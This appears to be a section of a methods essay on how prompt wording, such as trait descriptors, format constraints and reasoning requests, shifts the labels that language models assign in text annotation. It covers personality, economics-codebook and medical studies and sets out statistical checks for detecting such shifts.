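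Other experiments have found larger drops in accuracy, mostly on reasoning tasks, but their results point to different causes. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models on mathematics, science questions, logic puzzles and writing. In the six open models, asking for a format such as JSON, a standard layout for structured data, lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. By contrast, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that on 200 school mathematics problems, asking for a format lowered accuracy little or not at all, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3 8B and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B.

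The two results conflict less than they seem to. On Qwen3 8B, which both studies tested, Lee and colleagues also found that enforcing the format added only a small loss, about 2 points. They didn't test Llama, which had by far the largest loss in the other study. The studies may disagree about the effect of asking for a format because Lee and colleagues used harder problems. Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost nothing when Lee and colleagues asked for a format without enforcing it.

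Much of this loss may not apply to simple labelling. A model solving a mathematics problem needs to write out its reasoning, and Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting it reason first and format the answer afterwards. A prompt that asks for one digit already leaves no space for written reasoning, whether or not the software enforces that format.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives a proof that enforcing the expected format does no harm if the prompt and that format stay the same. A simpler argument supports a similar conclusion for the personality study. At temperature 0, an answer that already began with a digit would keep that digit. Forcing a digit would only add labels for texts that had none, so the number of correct labels could not fall.

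But those added labels may be skewed toward one class. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that in small models, strict formats turned many invalid answers into valid-looking wrong ones. A program that detects refusals and asks again would miss these errors, because a wrong "1" looks the same as a correct one.

The clearest sign of such a lean comes from a related task, in which a model must pick a software tool or decline to pick one. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), a forced list of tool names raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on one test from 49.5% to 78.1% by eliminating format errors. On another test, it lowered Qwen2.5 3B's reliability score from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because the model became more likely to name a tool even when none was suitable. A list of six kinds of manipulation with no "none" option could have the same effect on text labels. A forced choice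 between "present" and "absent" is safer because it includes the negative answer.

### Do valid answers come at the cost of class balance?

Di Cursi and colleagues present the positive bias as a side effect of prompts that make answers more usable. If validity and class balance traded off, balance would get worse where validity improved and stay the same elsewhere. The Essays results in the table are a test of this. The last column is positive recall minus negative recall.

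| Model and trait | Invalid answers | Gap between recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, Agreeableness | 85% → 0% | 0.63 → 0.08 |
| Phi-3, Conscientiousness | 84% → 0% | 0.61 → −0.15 |
| Phi-3, Extraversion | 80% → 0% | 0.53 → 0.68 |
| Phi-3, Openness | 81% → 0% | 0.71 → 0.95 |
| Phi-3, Neuroticism | 84% → 0% | 0.85 → 0.98 |
| Mistral, Openness | 0% → 0% | 0.22 → 0.50 |
| Mistral, Neuroticism | 0% → 0% | 0.39 → 0.99 |

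The Mistral rows are the strongest evidence against a trade-off. Mistral gave a valid answer for every essay with both prompts, so the enriched prompt could not improve validity, yet the balance became much worse. Phi-3's validity improved by about the same amount for all five traits, while its balance improved for two and worsened for three. Phi-3's "before" figures are each based on only a few hundred essays, whereas Mistral's cover every essay.

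The enriched prompt therefore had two separate effects, and a researcher can get the first, more valid answers, without the second. Restricting Phi-3's output to "0" or "1" would make all its answers to the minimal prompt valid without any descriptors. It would also supply the missing half of the comparison, which would take 12,335 one-digit answers to cover all 2,467 essays for five traits. The total probability of "0" and "1" before scaling would show which of those labels to distrust, since a label is much weaker evidence when that total is 2% than when it is 95%.

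## Does the shift appear in other tasks and in newer models?

Prompt wording also shifts labels in other tasks, and in much larger models than the four that Di Cursi and colleagues tested with both prompts. Depending on the task and the model, definitions or a request for reasoning can move labels towards "present", "absent" or a neutral category. Newer models still strongly favour certain labels. It is harder to say whether detailed prompts shift the labels of the most capable models, because the largest recent study of such prompts reports accuracy rather than the share of each label.

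### Trait descriptions in older models

V Ganesan, Lal and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Evaluation of GPT-3 for Zero-Shot Personality Estimation*, tried three ways of describing a personality trait to GPT-3. They gave the model 20 Facebook posts from each of 142 users and asked whether the user had the trait. One prompt added a textbook definition. Another added five words that people with the trait use often and five that they use rarely. The third added two questionnaire statements, one for each end of the trait. The last two prompts were balanced, unlike the lists in the later personality study.

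Each of the three additions helped a little. Averaged over the five traits, macro-F1 rose from 0.400 with the plain prompt to 0.419 with the definition, 0.441 with the words and 0.454 with the statements. Giving every user the most common label would have scored 0.379. Combining all three additions in one prompt lowered the score below that of the plain prompt.

GPT-3 also showed a favourability bias, leaning heavily towards high Openness and low Neuroticism. On Neuroticism, the plain prompt scored 0.333, exactly what a model gets on an evenly split dataset by giving everyone the same label. The balanced statements raised this only to 0.349, so they cannot have weakened the preference much. V Ganesan and colleagues did not publish label shares, so the larger gains on other traits could reflect better recognition or just a better balance between the labels.

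In *Can ChatGPT read who you are?*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2024) tested descriptors more directly. They asked 155 Czech speakers each to write four short letters, including a job application and an apology, and fill in a personality questionnaire. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) then scored each letter for each trait, with and without a description of the trait, and with the task placed either before or after the letter. The table shows the average scores, first without the description and then with it.

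| Trait | Scale | Self-report | Task before letter | Task after letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0–4 | 2.19 | 2.69 → 2.90 | 2.65 → 2.87 |
| Agreeableness | 0–4 | 2.73 | 2.78 → 2.75 | 2.74 → 2.83 |
| Conscientiousness | 0–2 | 1.28 | 1.15 → 1.47 | 1.69 → 1.69 |
| Neuroticism | 0–4 | 1.96 | 1.81 → 1.49 | 2.06 → 1.64 |
| Openness | 0–2 | 1.50 | 1.03 → 0.84 | 1.56 → 1.28 |

The descriptions raised Extraversion and lowered Neuroticism, as a favourability bias would. But they also lowered Openness, which a favourability bias or a bias toward the label "present" would have raised. Derner and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT had a "positivity bias" on all five traits, yet its average Openness score was below the self-reports in three of the four conditions.

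With the task first, ChatGPT rated only 9 of the 168 letters by introverts as low in Extraversion, and adding the description reduced this to none. The number of extraverts' letters that it correctly rated high rose from 183 to 227 out of 260. Derner and colleagues say that the descriptions made ChatGPT more accurate, but their measure of average error (root mean square error) rose in seven of the ten comparisons.

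When the prompt had no description, moving the task from before the letter to after it raised the average Openness score from 1.03 to 1.56 on a scale that goes up to 2. Adding the description changed the score by less than this in either position.

### Newer models still over-report Openness

In *LEX-EC*, Harbison and Goel (2026) tested five commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The texts were single Facebook statuses, posts in which 226 graduate students introduced themselves on a course forum, and the student essays that Di Cursi and colleagues used. For most comparisons, Harbison and Goel used a sample of 226 essays.

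The study has two main prompts. The basic prompt asks the model to classify each trait as "low" or "high". The linguistic prompt tells it to judge only by writing style, word choice and language patterns, and to explain its answers. Neither prompt describes the traits, so the study doesn't test descriptors. The difference between the prompts resembles the personality study's change from judging content to judging style.

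Harbison and Goel publish the true share of each label but not the predicted shares. However, two statistics that they do publish are enough to recover them. One is the correlation between predicted and true labels, and the other is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Let *p* be the prevalence, *q* the predicted positive rate, and *c* the share of texts that are positive in both sets of labels, minus *pq*. Then

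**correlation = c / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))**

**kappa = 2c / (p(1 − q) + q(1 − p))**

Since *p* is known, these are two equations with two unknowns. The solution must also give whole numbers of texts, and with only 226 texts, usually only one does. For example, 97 of the 226 students who introduced themselves scored high on Neuroticism. If a model labelled two students "high" and was wrong about both, *c* would be −0.0038, the correlation −0.082 and kappa −0.018. Those are the published values for GPT-5.4-mini with the basic prompt, so it labelled two students "high". With the linguistic prompt, it labelled three.

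The same calculation gives the number of essays that each model labelled "high" for Openness. The true number was 116, or 51%.

| Model | Basic prompt | Linguistic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 186 (82%) | 189 (84%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 197 (87%) | 200 (88%) |
| o3-mini | 199 (88%) | 196 (87%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 189 (84%) | 189 (84%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 219 (97%) | 210 (93%) |

Even without descriptors, all five models had a large positive bias, larger than that of Llama 3.1 8B with the minimal prompt. Asking about style instead of content moved the rate by at most four percentage points, and not always in the same direction. This is some evidence that the change of framing did not cause the shift in the personality study, though these are different models and their rates had less room to rise.

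The Neuroticism results are harder to interpret. The models labelled almost none of the introductions "high", which looks like a favourability bias, but students may also show few signs of worry when greeting their classmates. In the essay sample, every model gave 85% to 94% of the texts the same Neuroticism label under both prompts. Exactly half of these writers scored high, so the two statistics would be identical whichever label the models favoured.

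How strongly the model favours one label also depends on the trait. On all 2,468 essays, GPT-5.4-mini's correlation and kappa for Conscientiousness were both 0.220, which is possible only if it labelled about half the writers conscientious. For Neuroticism, the correlation was 0.115 and kappa was 0.044, so it gave about 96% of the essays the same label.

To find out what evidence the labels depend on, Harbison and Goel masked the texts, replacing everything with underscores except grammatical words, such as "the" and "not", and words for emotions and ways of thinking. For GPT-5.4-mini on the full set of essays, masking nearly halved the correlation for Conscientiousness, from 0.220 to 0.121, but hardly changed it for Openness (0.168 to 0.158) or Agreeableness (0.151 to 0.150). The share of writers labelled open still fell, from about 84% to about 71%. Words about particular topics therefore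 seem to have made the model more likely to give the "high" label without helping it much to identify open writers.

In the introductions, Extraversion was the only trait that most combinations of model and prompt could detect. Seven of the ten combinations detected it without masking, but only two did with masking. For single Facebook statuses, only 4 of 50 correlations were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three.

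The linguistic prompt had a clearer effect on the models' explanations than on their labels. Harbison and Goel classified GPT-4o-mini's explanations of its Extraversion labels for the introductions. With a prompt that asked for any kind of evidence, 50% of the explanations cited only language, compared with 68% with the linguistic prompt. A change in a model's explanations is therefore poor evidence that its labels have changed.

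Personality isn't necessarily easier to detect in other kinds of text. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, had GPT-4.1 Mini score personality from interviews with 518 adults. The model's scores correlated best with the questionnaire scores on Conscientiousness, at only 0.25.

### Better accuracy can hide a shift

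Many researchers have codebooks, which are detailed instructions they wrote for human coders. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, tested whether codebooks work as prompts, using three from experimental economics. One separates promises from empty talk in chat messages between players of a game. The other two grade how many steps ahead a player reasons about other players' choices, one in a voting game and the other in a set of coordination games.

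The study used about 703,000 requests to two commercial models, GPT 5.4 and the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and two open models, the 397-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.5. The minimal prompt had one line about the labels. The full codebook added category rules, a description of the game and, for the reasoning tasks, the underlying theory. A third version also included the codebook's worked examples, so it was not zero-shot. The table gives accuracy for the three versions in that order.

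| Model | Promises | Reasoning, voting game | Reasoning, coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 73% → 74% → 88% | 47% → 81% → 84% | 50% → 81% → 82% |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 61% → 64% → 72% | 53% → 70% → 78% | 53% → 69% → 71% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 71% → 66% → 87% | 50% → 83% → 84% | 44% → 75% → 78% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64% → 63% → 79% | 53% → 71% → 83% | 39% → 64% → 68% |

GPT 5.4 with worked examples reached 82% to 88% agreement with humans, and the other models ranged from 68% to 87%. Çelebi and Penczynski's summary gives the first range for all four models. The test covered only messages on which two human coders had agreed, which probably left out the hardest cases.

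Adding detail to the prompt helped most when the categories were technical. Levels of strategic reasoning come from game theory, and a model can hardly guess their definitions from a one-line prompt. For promises, which are an everyday idea, giving the full rules without examples made little difference to GPT 5.4 and lowered the larger Qwen model's accuracy by about four points.

Çelebi and Penczynski also report that extra content can hurt small models, but their accuracy figures support this only for background material. In the voting game, the small models did best with the full category rules and little or no background on the game and theory. On the reasoning tasks, the full codebook raised both small models' accuracy by 16 to 26 points.

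Surface changes, which included varying the layout, removing the role or the opening task description, and paraphrasing the prompt, did not consistently raise or lower accuracy. With the minimal prompt, four of twelve layout changes significantly improved the smaller Qwen model's accuracy and two reduced it. With the full codebook, layout had little effect on any model. Making the codebook 50% to 275% longer had no significant effect on GPT 5.4's accuracy, whether the added text was relevant explanation or irrelevant material. Both kinds of added text did affect the smaller models in the zero-shot condition, so prompt length remains a possible cause of shifts in small models.

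None of this rules out a shift, because the article's main results give accuracy rather than the share of messages given each label. On promises, GPT 5.4 made errors on 26.8% of messages with the minimal prompt and 25.8% with the full codebook. The predicted positive rate would have changed by less than one percentage point if the mix of errors stayed the same, but by more than 50 if all the errors were missed promises under one prompt and false alarms under the other.

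The significance test can also miss a shift in labels. Çelebi and Penczynski used McNemar's test, which compares how many texts each of two prompts labelled correctly when the other did not. In the invented example of prompts A and B, switching from A to B could correct the labels of 20 texts and introduce errors in 20 others. The test would find no difference, although the predicted positive rate had risen by 40 points.

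Adding 21 worked examples to the full codebook raised GPT 5.4's accuracy on promises by 14 points and the larger Qwen model's by about 20. This suggests that the problem may have been the threshold for how firm a statement must be to count as a promise, which examples can convey but rules may not. But the examples could also have helped the models recognise promises. The data are public, so anyone can check by counting the labels.

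Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Alignment Between Human and Machine Codes* that ordinary differences in how people define a psychological construct had large effects. They looked for gratitude in Reddit posts, and for "negative core beliefs" and "positive meaning making" in expressive writing by women, most of whom had a history of mental illness or had recently experienced sexual assault. Negative core beliefs are sweeping negative judgements about oneself, others or the world, and positive meaning making is finding some good that came out of a bad event.

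For each construct, the researchers wrote five definitions, five task instructions and several rules for borderline cases, and combined them at random into 50 prompts. They picked the best and worst prompts on one set of texts and compared them on another. The table shows the F1 score of the positive class for the worst prompt, then the best.

| Construct | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.77 → 0.85 |
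| Negative core beliefs | 0.52 → 0.70 | 0.40 → 0.68 |
| Positive meaning making | 0.53 → 0.66 | 0.33 → 0.66 |

Adding a role or asking the model to reason step by step did not significantly improve any of these zero-shot prompts, so the definition and the task instruction mattered more.

The F1 scores don't show whether the better prompt led Llama to label more or fewer texts positive. Human coders found positive meaning making in 46 of the 294 comparison texts. Llama's score of 0.33 could come from labelling only 9 texts positive, all correctly, or from labelling 237 positive, including all 46 true cases. Its best score, 0.66, is possible with anywhere from 24 to 94 positive labels. The number of positive labels could therefore have risen from 9 to as many as 94, or fallen from 237 to as few as 24.

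Anglin and colleagues report precision and recall for the final prompts, which also included worked examples. Recall divided by precision gives the ratio of texts the model labeled positive to texts the human coders labeled positive. By this measure, GPT-4 found positive meaning making in about 29% more texts than the coders did, but negative core beliefs in about 9% fewer. Even with carefully chosen prompts, one model can overcount one construct and undercount another in the same kind of writing.

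### Medical texts

Medical studies more often report results for each class, which makes shifts visible. In *Benchmarking large language models for pathogen–disease classification in post-acute infection syndromes*, Khalid, Wölker and colleagues (2026) asked 19 open models whether the abstract of a medical paper reports a link between a given pathogen and a given disease. With a plain zero-shot prompt, Llama 3.1 70B had a recall of 0.96 for real links but a negative recall (specificity) of only 0.56, meaning it found nearly every link but also reported one in 44% of the abstracts that had none.

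Those two numbers come from a single prompt, so they show a skew rather than a shift. With the same plain prompt, two models trained on medical text skewed in opposite directions. BioMistral 7B had a positive recall of 0.97 and a negative recall of 0.10, while PMC-LLaMA had 0.05 and 0.95.

Khalid and colleagues also tested 16 of the models with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning but gave no examples. Comparing these results with those from the plain prompt can reveal a shift. The table shows the plain prompt first. The predicted positive rates assume that 34% of the abstracts report a link because that share best fits the published precision figures, although the paper describes the dataset as 30% positive.

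| Model | Positive recall | Negative recall | Predicted positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.96 → 0.99 | 0.56 → 0.26 | 62% → 83% |
| Mistral Small 22B | 0.82 → 0.92 | 0.81 → 0.48 | 40% → 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 → 0.75 | 0.82 → 0.54 | 34% → 56% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 → 0.66 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 42% → 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.97 → 0.82 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 84% → 52% |

Asking for reasoning increased the share of positive labels for 12 of the 16 models. Writing about how a pathogen might relate to a disease may lead a model to infer a link that the abstract doesn't report, though the study did not test this explanation. For the last model in the table, which was trained to reason, the share of positive labels fell sharply and accuracy improved. Some of the apparent false positives may be abstracts whose correct label is debatable, because a second annotator agreed with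 the first on only 75% of a sample of 200 abstracts.

Adding definitions shifted labels in a small study of cancer treatment. Mergen, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted tumor board decision-making in pancreatic oncology*, gave Llama 3.3 70B the records of 42 patients with newly diagnosed pancreatic cancer. The model predicted which of three treatments a panel of specialists had chosen: immediate surgery, chemotherapy before possible surgery (neoadjuvant), or palliative care. The plain prompt named the task, and the enriched prompt added label definitions and an explicit structure for the task. The number of patients the model assigned to each treatment can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

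| Treatment | Specialists | Plain prompt | Enriched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate surgery | 12 | 24 | 14 |
| Neoadjuvant chemotherapy | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Palliative care | 23 | 17 | 28 |

The enriched prompt moved the labels away from surgery and towards palliative care. Accuracy rose from 67% to 79%, because Llama had recommended surgery for twice as many patients as the specialists did. But with the enriched prompt, Llama chose palliative care too often and missed all seven neoadjuvant patients, assigning five of them to palliative care. Those five could have lost a chance of a cure. With only 42 patients, the gain in accuracy could be due to chance. The definitions and the task structure also changed together, so their effects can't be separated.

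### Does a larger or newer model solve the problem?

Larger models make better use of detailed instructions, but their labels are not necessarily balanced. On the medical abstracts, Llama 3.1 8B predicted links at about the true rate with the plain prompt, while Llama 3.1 70B predicted nearly twice as many as there were. The 70B model was still slightly better at telling links from non-links, with an average recall of 0.76 against 0.74. In the Qwen2.5 family, the larger model's labels were more balanced than the smaller model's.

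A newer release may not help either. On the abstracts, Llama 3.3 70B had recalls of 0.95 and 0.56, almost the same as Llama 3.1 70B. On the essays, GPT-5.4-mini over-reported Openness about as much as the 2024 models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

Results from Çelebi and Penczynski may help explain why leans persist. They compared the labels GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT 5.4 gave when using the full codebook with examples. On promises, agreement between successive models was about 0.9 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), whereas two human coders reached only 0.48 before they resolved their disagreements. Çelebi and Penczynski see the models' agreement as good for replication, but models that agree this closely must also share many of their errors, so repeating an analysis with the next release is a weak check for bias.

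The most capable model in these comparisons is GPT 5.4, from March 2026, but its results include only accuracy. The results that include label shares come from smaller or older models, so it is still unknown whether descriptors shift the labels of the newest flagship models. The effect may be small on easy tasks, as it was when Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested recent models as judges.

### The direction of the shift in each task

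The table lists comparisons from this and earlier sections where the prompt changed but the texts stayed essentially the same. Changes are in percentage points unless the table gives a scale. The toxicity figures are averages over slightly different sets of texts.

| Task | Model | Prompt change | Direction of shift | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality, essays | Llama 3.1 8B | Trait descriptors, new role and question | Towards "present", by 6 to 24 | Di Cursi and colleagues |
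| Extraversion, letters | GPT-3.5 | Trait description | Towards high, by 0.2 on a 0–4 scale | Derner and colleagues |
| Neuroticism, letters | GPT-3.5 | Trait description | Towards low, by 0.3 to 0.4 on a 0–4 scale | Derner and colleagues |
| Openness, letters | GPT-3.5 | Trait description | Towards low, by 0.2 to 0.3 on a 0–2 scale | Derner and colleagues |
| Openness, essays | Five models, including GPT-5.4-mini | Judge by language only, and explain | Mixed, from −4 to +1 | Harbison and Goel |
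| Toxicity | Nine models | Narrow definitions | Towards "not toxic", by 7 and 12 | Casanova and colleagues |
| Toxicity | Nine models | Broad definitions | Towards "toxic", by 9 and 13 | Casanova and colleagues |
| Film reviews | GPT-3.5 | Request for an explanation | Towards neutral, by 34 | Atreja and colleagues |
| Relation between two sentences | Mistral 7B | Focus on uncertainty | Towards neutral, by 24 | Kim and colleagues |
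| Pathogen–disease links | Llama 3.1 70B | Step-by-step reasoning | Towards "link", by 21 | Khalid and colleagues |
| Pathogen–disease links | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Step-by-step reasoning | Towards "no link", by 32 | Khalid and colleagues |
| Cancer treatment | Llama 3.3 70B | Label definitions and task structure | Towards palliative care, by 26 | Mergen and colleagues |
| Positive meaning making | Llama 3.3 | Different definition and instruction | Unknown, F1 only | Anglin and colleagues |
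| Promises | GPT 5.4 | Full codebook | Unknown, accuracy only | Çelebi and Penczynski |

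## How can a prompt-induced shift be detected?

A researcher can detect a shift by running both prompts on the same texts and comparing the answers, which requires no true labels. Finding out whether the shift made the answers better or worse requires a sample of texts with true labels.

### Counting the flips

In this invented example, a model labels 500 texts with a minimal prompt and then with an enriched one. The example assumes that every answer is valid, because missing answers would need separate treatment.

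| | Enriched prompt: "present" | Enriched prompt: "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimal prompt: "present"** | 190 | 20 |
| **Minimal prompt: "absent"** | 70 | 220 |

The predicted positive rate rises from 42% (210 texts) to 52% (260 texts), a shift of 10 points. Behind it are 90 flips, 70 towards "present" and 20 towards "absent". If the change of prompt had no overall effect on the rate, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the flips depart from that:

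**(flips to "present" − flips to "absent")² / total flips**

Here the test statistic is 50² / 90 = 27.8. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so this shift is almost certainly real. The shift's standard error is the square root of (total flips − difference² / number of texts), divided by the number of texts. This gives 1.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about 6 to 14 points.

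With fewer than about 25 flips, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is safer. Nine flips one way and two the other give 4.45 by the formula, which looks significant, but coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven 6.5% of the time. The test must also compare the labels themselves. Çelebi and Penczynski instead compared whether each label was correct, which can miss a shift entirely.

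Flip counts also reveal changes that don't show up in the predicted positive rate. If 48 texts flipped one way and 42 the other, the rate would move by about one point even though 18% of the texts had changed label. These flips hardly affect an estimate of how common a property is, but they matter a great deal to anyone who uses the individual labels. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on sentence pairs, 24% of pairs received more than one label across four prompts with Qwen3 4B, 35% with Mistral 7B and 57% with SmolLM2.

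Di Cursi and colleagues did not publish flip counts, so the exact number of students whose labels depended on the prompt is unknown. Their recalls do give a range. On Agreeableness, Llama labelled about 446 more essays "present" with the enriched prompt than with the minimal one. Between about 446 and 1,980 of the roughly 2,460 labels could have flipped to produce that difference. Even with 1,980 flips, McNemar's formula gives a statistic of about 100, so the shift is not chance.

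The test assumes that the texts are independent, which is false when one person wrote several of them, as in the Pandora dataset. A bootstrap can allow for this. It recalculates the shift on many random resamples of the data and uses the spread of the results to estimate the error. Laubrock resampled whole groups of related texts instead of single texts, and the same method would work when grouping texts by author.

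Running each prompt twice also helps, because some labels may flip even when the prompt stays the same. The temperature should not change between runs. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three models on factual questions and found that changing the temperature altered both their threshold and their discrimination.

### The descriptors or one particular wording?

A significant difference between two prompts applies only to those two wordings. To attribute the shift to the descriptors, a researcher needs several paraphrases of each prompt, with the descriptors in all of the enriched versions and none of the minimal ones. Suppose five minimal prompts give predicted positive rates of 38%, 41%, 42%, 44% and 45%, and five enriched prompts give 47%, 50%, 52%, 54% and 57%. The average difference is 10 points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 15 points that accounts for the variation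 between wordings. If the minimal prompts had ranged from 30% to 55%, a 10-point difference between one minimal prompt and one enriched prompt would have been weak evidence that the descriptors caused the shift.

Kim and colleagues used one wording for each instruction, but they recommend using sets of paraphrases in future work. Laubrock's results show why one wording may not be enough. He compared six base models with their assistant versions on three kinds of text, which gave 18 comparisons. On average, the assistants were worse at telling AI-written texts from human ones under all three versions of the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 individual comparisons showed this result under every version.

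Four further checks help to locate the cause of a shift.

| Check | Change to the prompt | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | List "absent" before "present" | A preference for a position |
| Label names | Let 1 mean "absent" and 0 mean "present" | A preference for a symbol |
| Reversed question | Ask whether the trait is absent | A preference for "yes" or "no" |
| Neutral input | Replace the text with "N/A" or nothing | A push that needs no text |

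Option order can matter more than anything else in the prompt. Laubrock asked the base version of OLMo 2 7B whether chat messages came from a person or an AI. It favoured "AI" for 89% of the messages with one order of the options and for none with the other. He ran every prompt in both orders and averaged the scores, which keeps the effect of option order from being mistaken for an effect of the descriptors.

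The results of swapping the label names are easiest to interpret as log-odds. Suppose that for one essay the model's log-odds of "1" are +1.5 when 1 means "present". After the swap, 0 means "present", and the log-odds of "0" are +0.3. Half the sum of these values, 0.9, is the lean towards "present" whichever digit stands for it, and half the difference, 0.6, is the preference for the digit 1. If the descriptors raised only the preference for the digit, relabelling the options would be a better remedy than rewriting the descriptors.

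The reversed question works in the same way, but "Is Openness absent?" is not always the exact opposite of "Is Openness present?" A student with middling Openness might reasonably get a "no" to both, so some contradictions will come from the trait rather than the model.

Running both prompts on a neutral input, such as an empty text, can reveal a shift. The idea comes from Zhao and colleagues' 2021 calibration method. If an empty text gives log-odds for "present" of −0.4 with the minimal prompt and +0.9 with the enriched one, the enriched prompt has raised the log-odds by 1.3 without any evidence from the text. Only the change is informative, because an empty text shows no Openness, so "absent" is a defensible answer and a low starting value doesn't indicate bias.

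The next step is to compare that push with the average change on real texts. If the two are similar, the descriptors probably push every text by about the same amount. The two may differ, particularly in models trained as assistants. When Laubrock raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, the log-odds in base models rose by nearly the same amount for every text, with a standard deviation of at most 0.33. In the assistant versions, the standard deviation reached 3.14. One empty input could therefore be a very poor guide to the change on real texts, and it is better to use several different neutral inputs.

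### Stable labels can still be biased

In *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024) summarised such tests in a single score by adapting the reliability measures that social scientists use for human coders. They treated repeated runs of one prompt like one coder coding the same texts again, and runs of automatically generated paraphrases like several coders coding the same texts. They tried the method on six datasets, including senators' tweets, party manifestos and survey answers, and released software for it.

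A researcher can compute the score without true labels, and so can discard an unstable prompt before paying anyone to code texts by hand. But the score measures only consistency, and Barrie and colleagues point out that a stable model may be consistently wrong.

An agreement score is also poorly suited to finding the shift in the personality study. Paraphrases of an enriched prompt all keep the descriptors, so if the descriptors push every version towards "present" by the same amount, the versions will agree and the score will be high. A researcher would have to compare the enriched prompts with the minimal ones, and even then low agreement would not show which way the labels had moved.

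Reliability scores usually correct for the agreement expected by chance, which makes them hard to interpret when nearly all labels are the same. The score is (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). In the invented cases below, two paraphrases have the same predicted positive rate.

| Predicted positive rate | Texts with the same label | Agreement by chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
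| 50% | 92% | 50% | 0.84 |
| 95% | 92% | 90.5% | 0.16 |
| 95% | 99.5% | 90.5% | 0.95 |

The middle row looks unstable, although its prompts disagree on no more texts than those in the top row. The bottom row looks excellent, but it would look just as good if only half the texts were truly positive. Reports should therefore always give the predicted positive rate alongside the score.

### Do people shift too?

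Human coders also respond to their instructions, so a shift in a model's labels is not necessarily a malfunction. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested this by giving people and five open models the same variants of a prompt. The changes included reversing the list of labels, introducing typing errors, adding definitions and asking for a confidence rating. The human study had two tasks, rating a text's offensiveness and naming its emotion, with ten prompts for each. Ten people judged each text under each prompt, and nobody saw more than one version of a task. The models answered 100 times per text.

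Li and colleagues then measured how far each variant shifted the distribution of answers from the basic prompt's, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models.

A trivial change of conjunction scored 0.31 and 0.32 for people on the two tasks, against 0.02 to 0.10 for the models. Most of the human score must therefore be ordinary disagreement among small groups, and Li and colleagues also attribute it to the smaller samples. The higher human scores therefore don't show that people are more sensitive to wording. How much the scores varied from one variant to another is more informative. The standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for the models, so which part of the prompt had changed mattered much more for the models.

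Significance tests did find that some prompt changes affected people's answers. People judged offensiveness differently when they were given definitions of the task and the labels, shown the labels in reverse order, or asked to rate their confidence. For emotions, defining the task alone made no detectable difference. The tests treat all answers as independent, but each person judged about 20 texts, so a few unusually lenient people could have produced some of these results.

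Divergence doesn't show the direction of a shift, so the study can't establish whether definitions moved people and models towards the same labels. Researchers who can hire human coders could test this by giving each prompt to a separate group and comparing the change in the coders' positive rate with the change in the model's. If both rates change by the same amount, the descriptors have probably changed what the label means. If only the model's rate changes, a fault in the model is more likely.

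The study also supports checking option order. On irony detection, reversing the order of the labels changed the answers of four of the five models more than adding definitions did. Llama 3.3 70B was the most stable model overall. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Separating the threshold from discrimination

When a labelled sample is available, the essential figures are the positive and negative recall under each prompt. Three summaries help to interpret them. Let *H* be the positive recall, known as the hit rate in signal detection theory, and let *F* be the false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus the negative recall.

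**Youden's J = positive recall + negative recall − 1 = H − F**

**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]**

J is 0 when the labels carry no information about the true classes and 1 when they are perfect. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In the theory, the evidence in positive and negative texts forms two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the measure of discrimination. The criterion *c* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative *c* means a lean towards "present", and a positive *c* means a lean towards "absent".

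With the minimal prompt, Llama's *H* on Openness is 0.84 and its *F* is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. This makes d′ 0.99 − 0.52 = 0.47 and *c* −½ (0.99 + 0.52) = −0.76. The table shows the same calculation for both prompts and for Agreeableness, beside the usual scores from Di Cursi and colleagues.

| Llama 3.1 8B on Essays | Openness | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Negative recall | 0.30 → 0.03 | 0.52 → 0.36 |
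| Positive recall | 0.84 → 0.98 | 0.53 → 0.73 |
| Youden's J | 0.14 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.09 |
| d′ | 0.47 → 0.17 | 0.13 → 0.25 |
| Criterion c | −0.76 → −1.97 | −0.01 → −0.49 |
| Accuracy | 57.9% → 52.0% | 52.3% → 56.0% |
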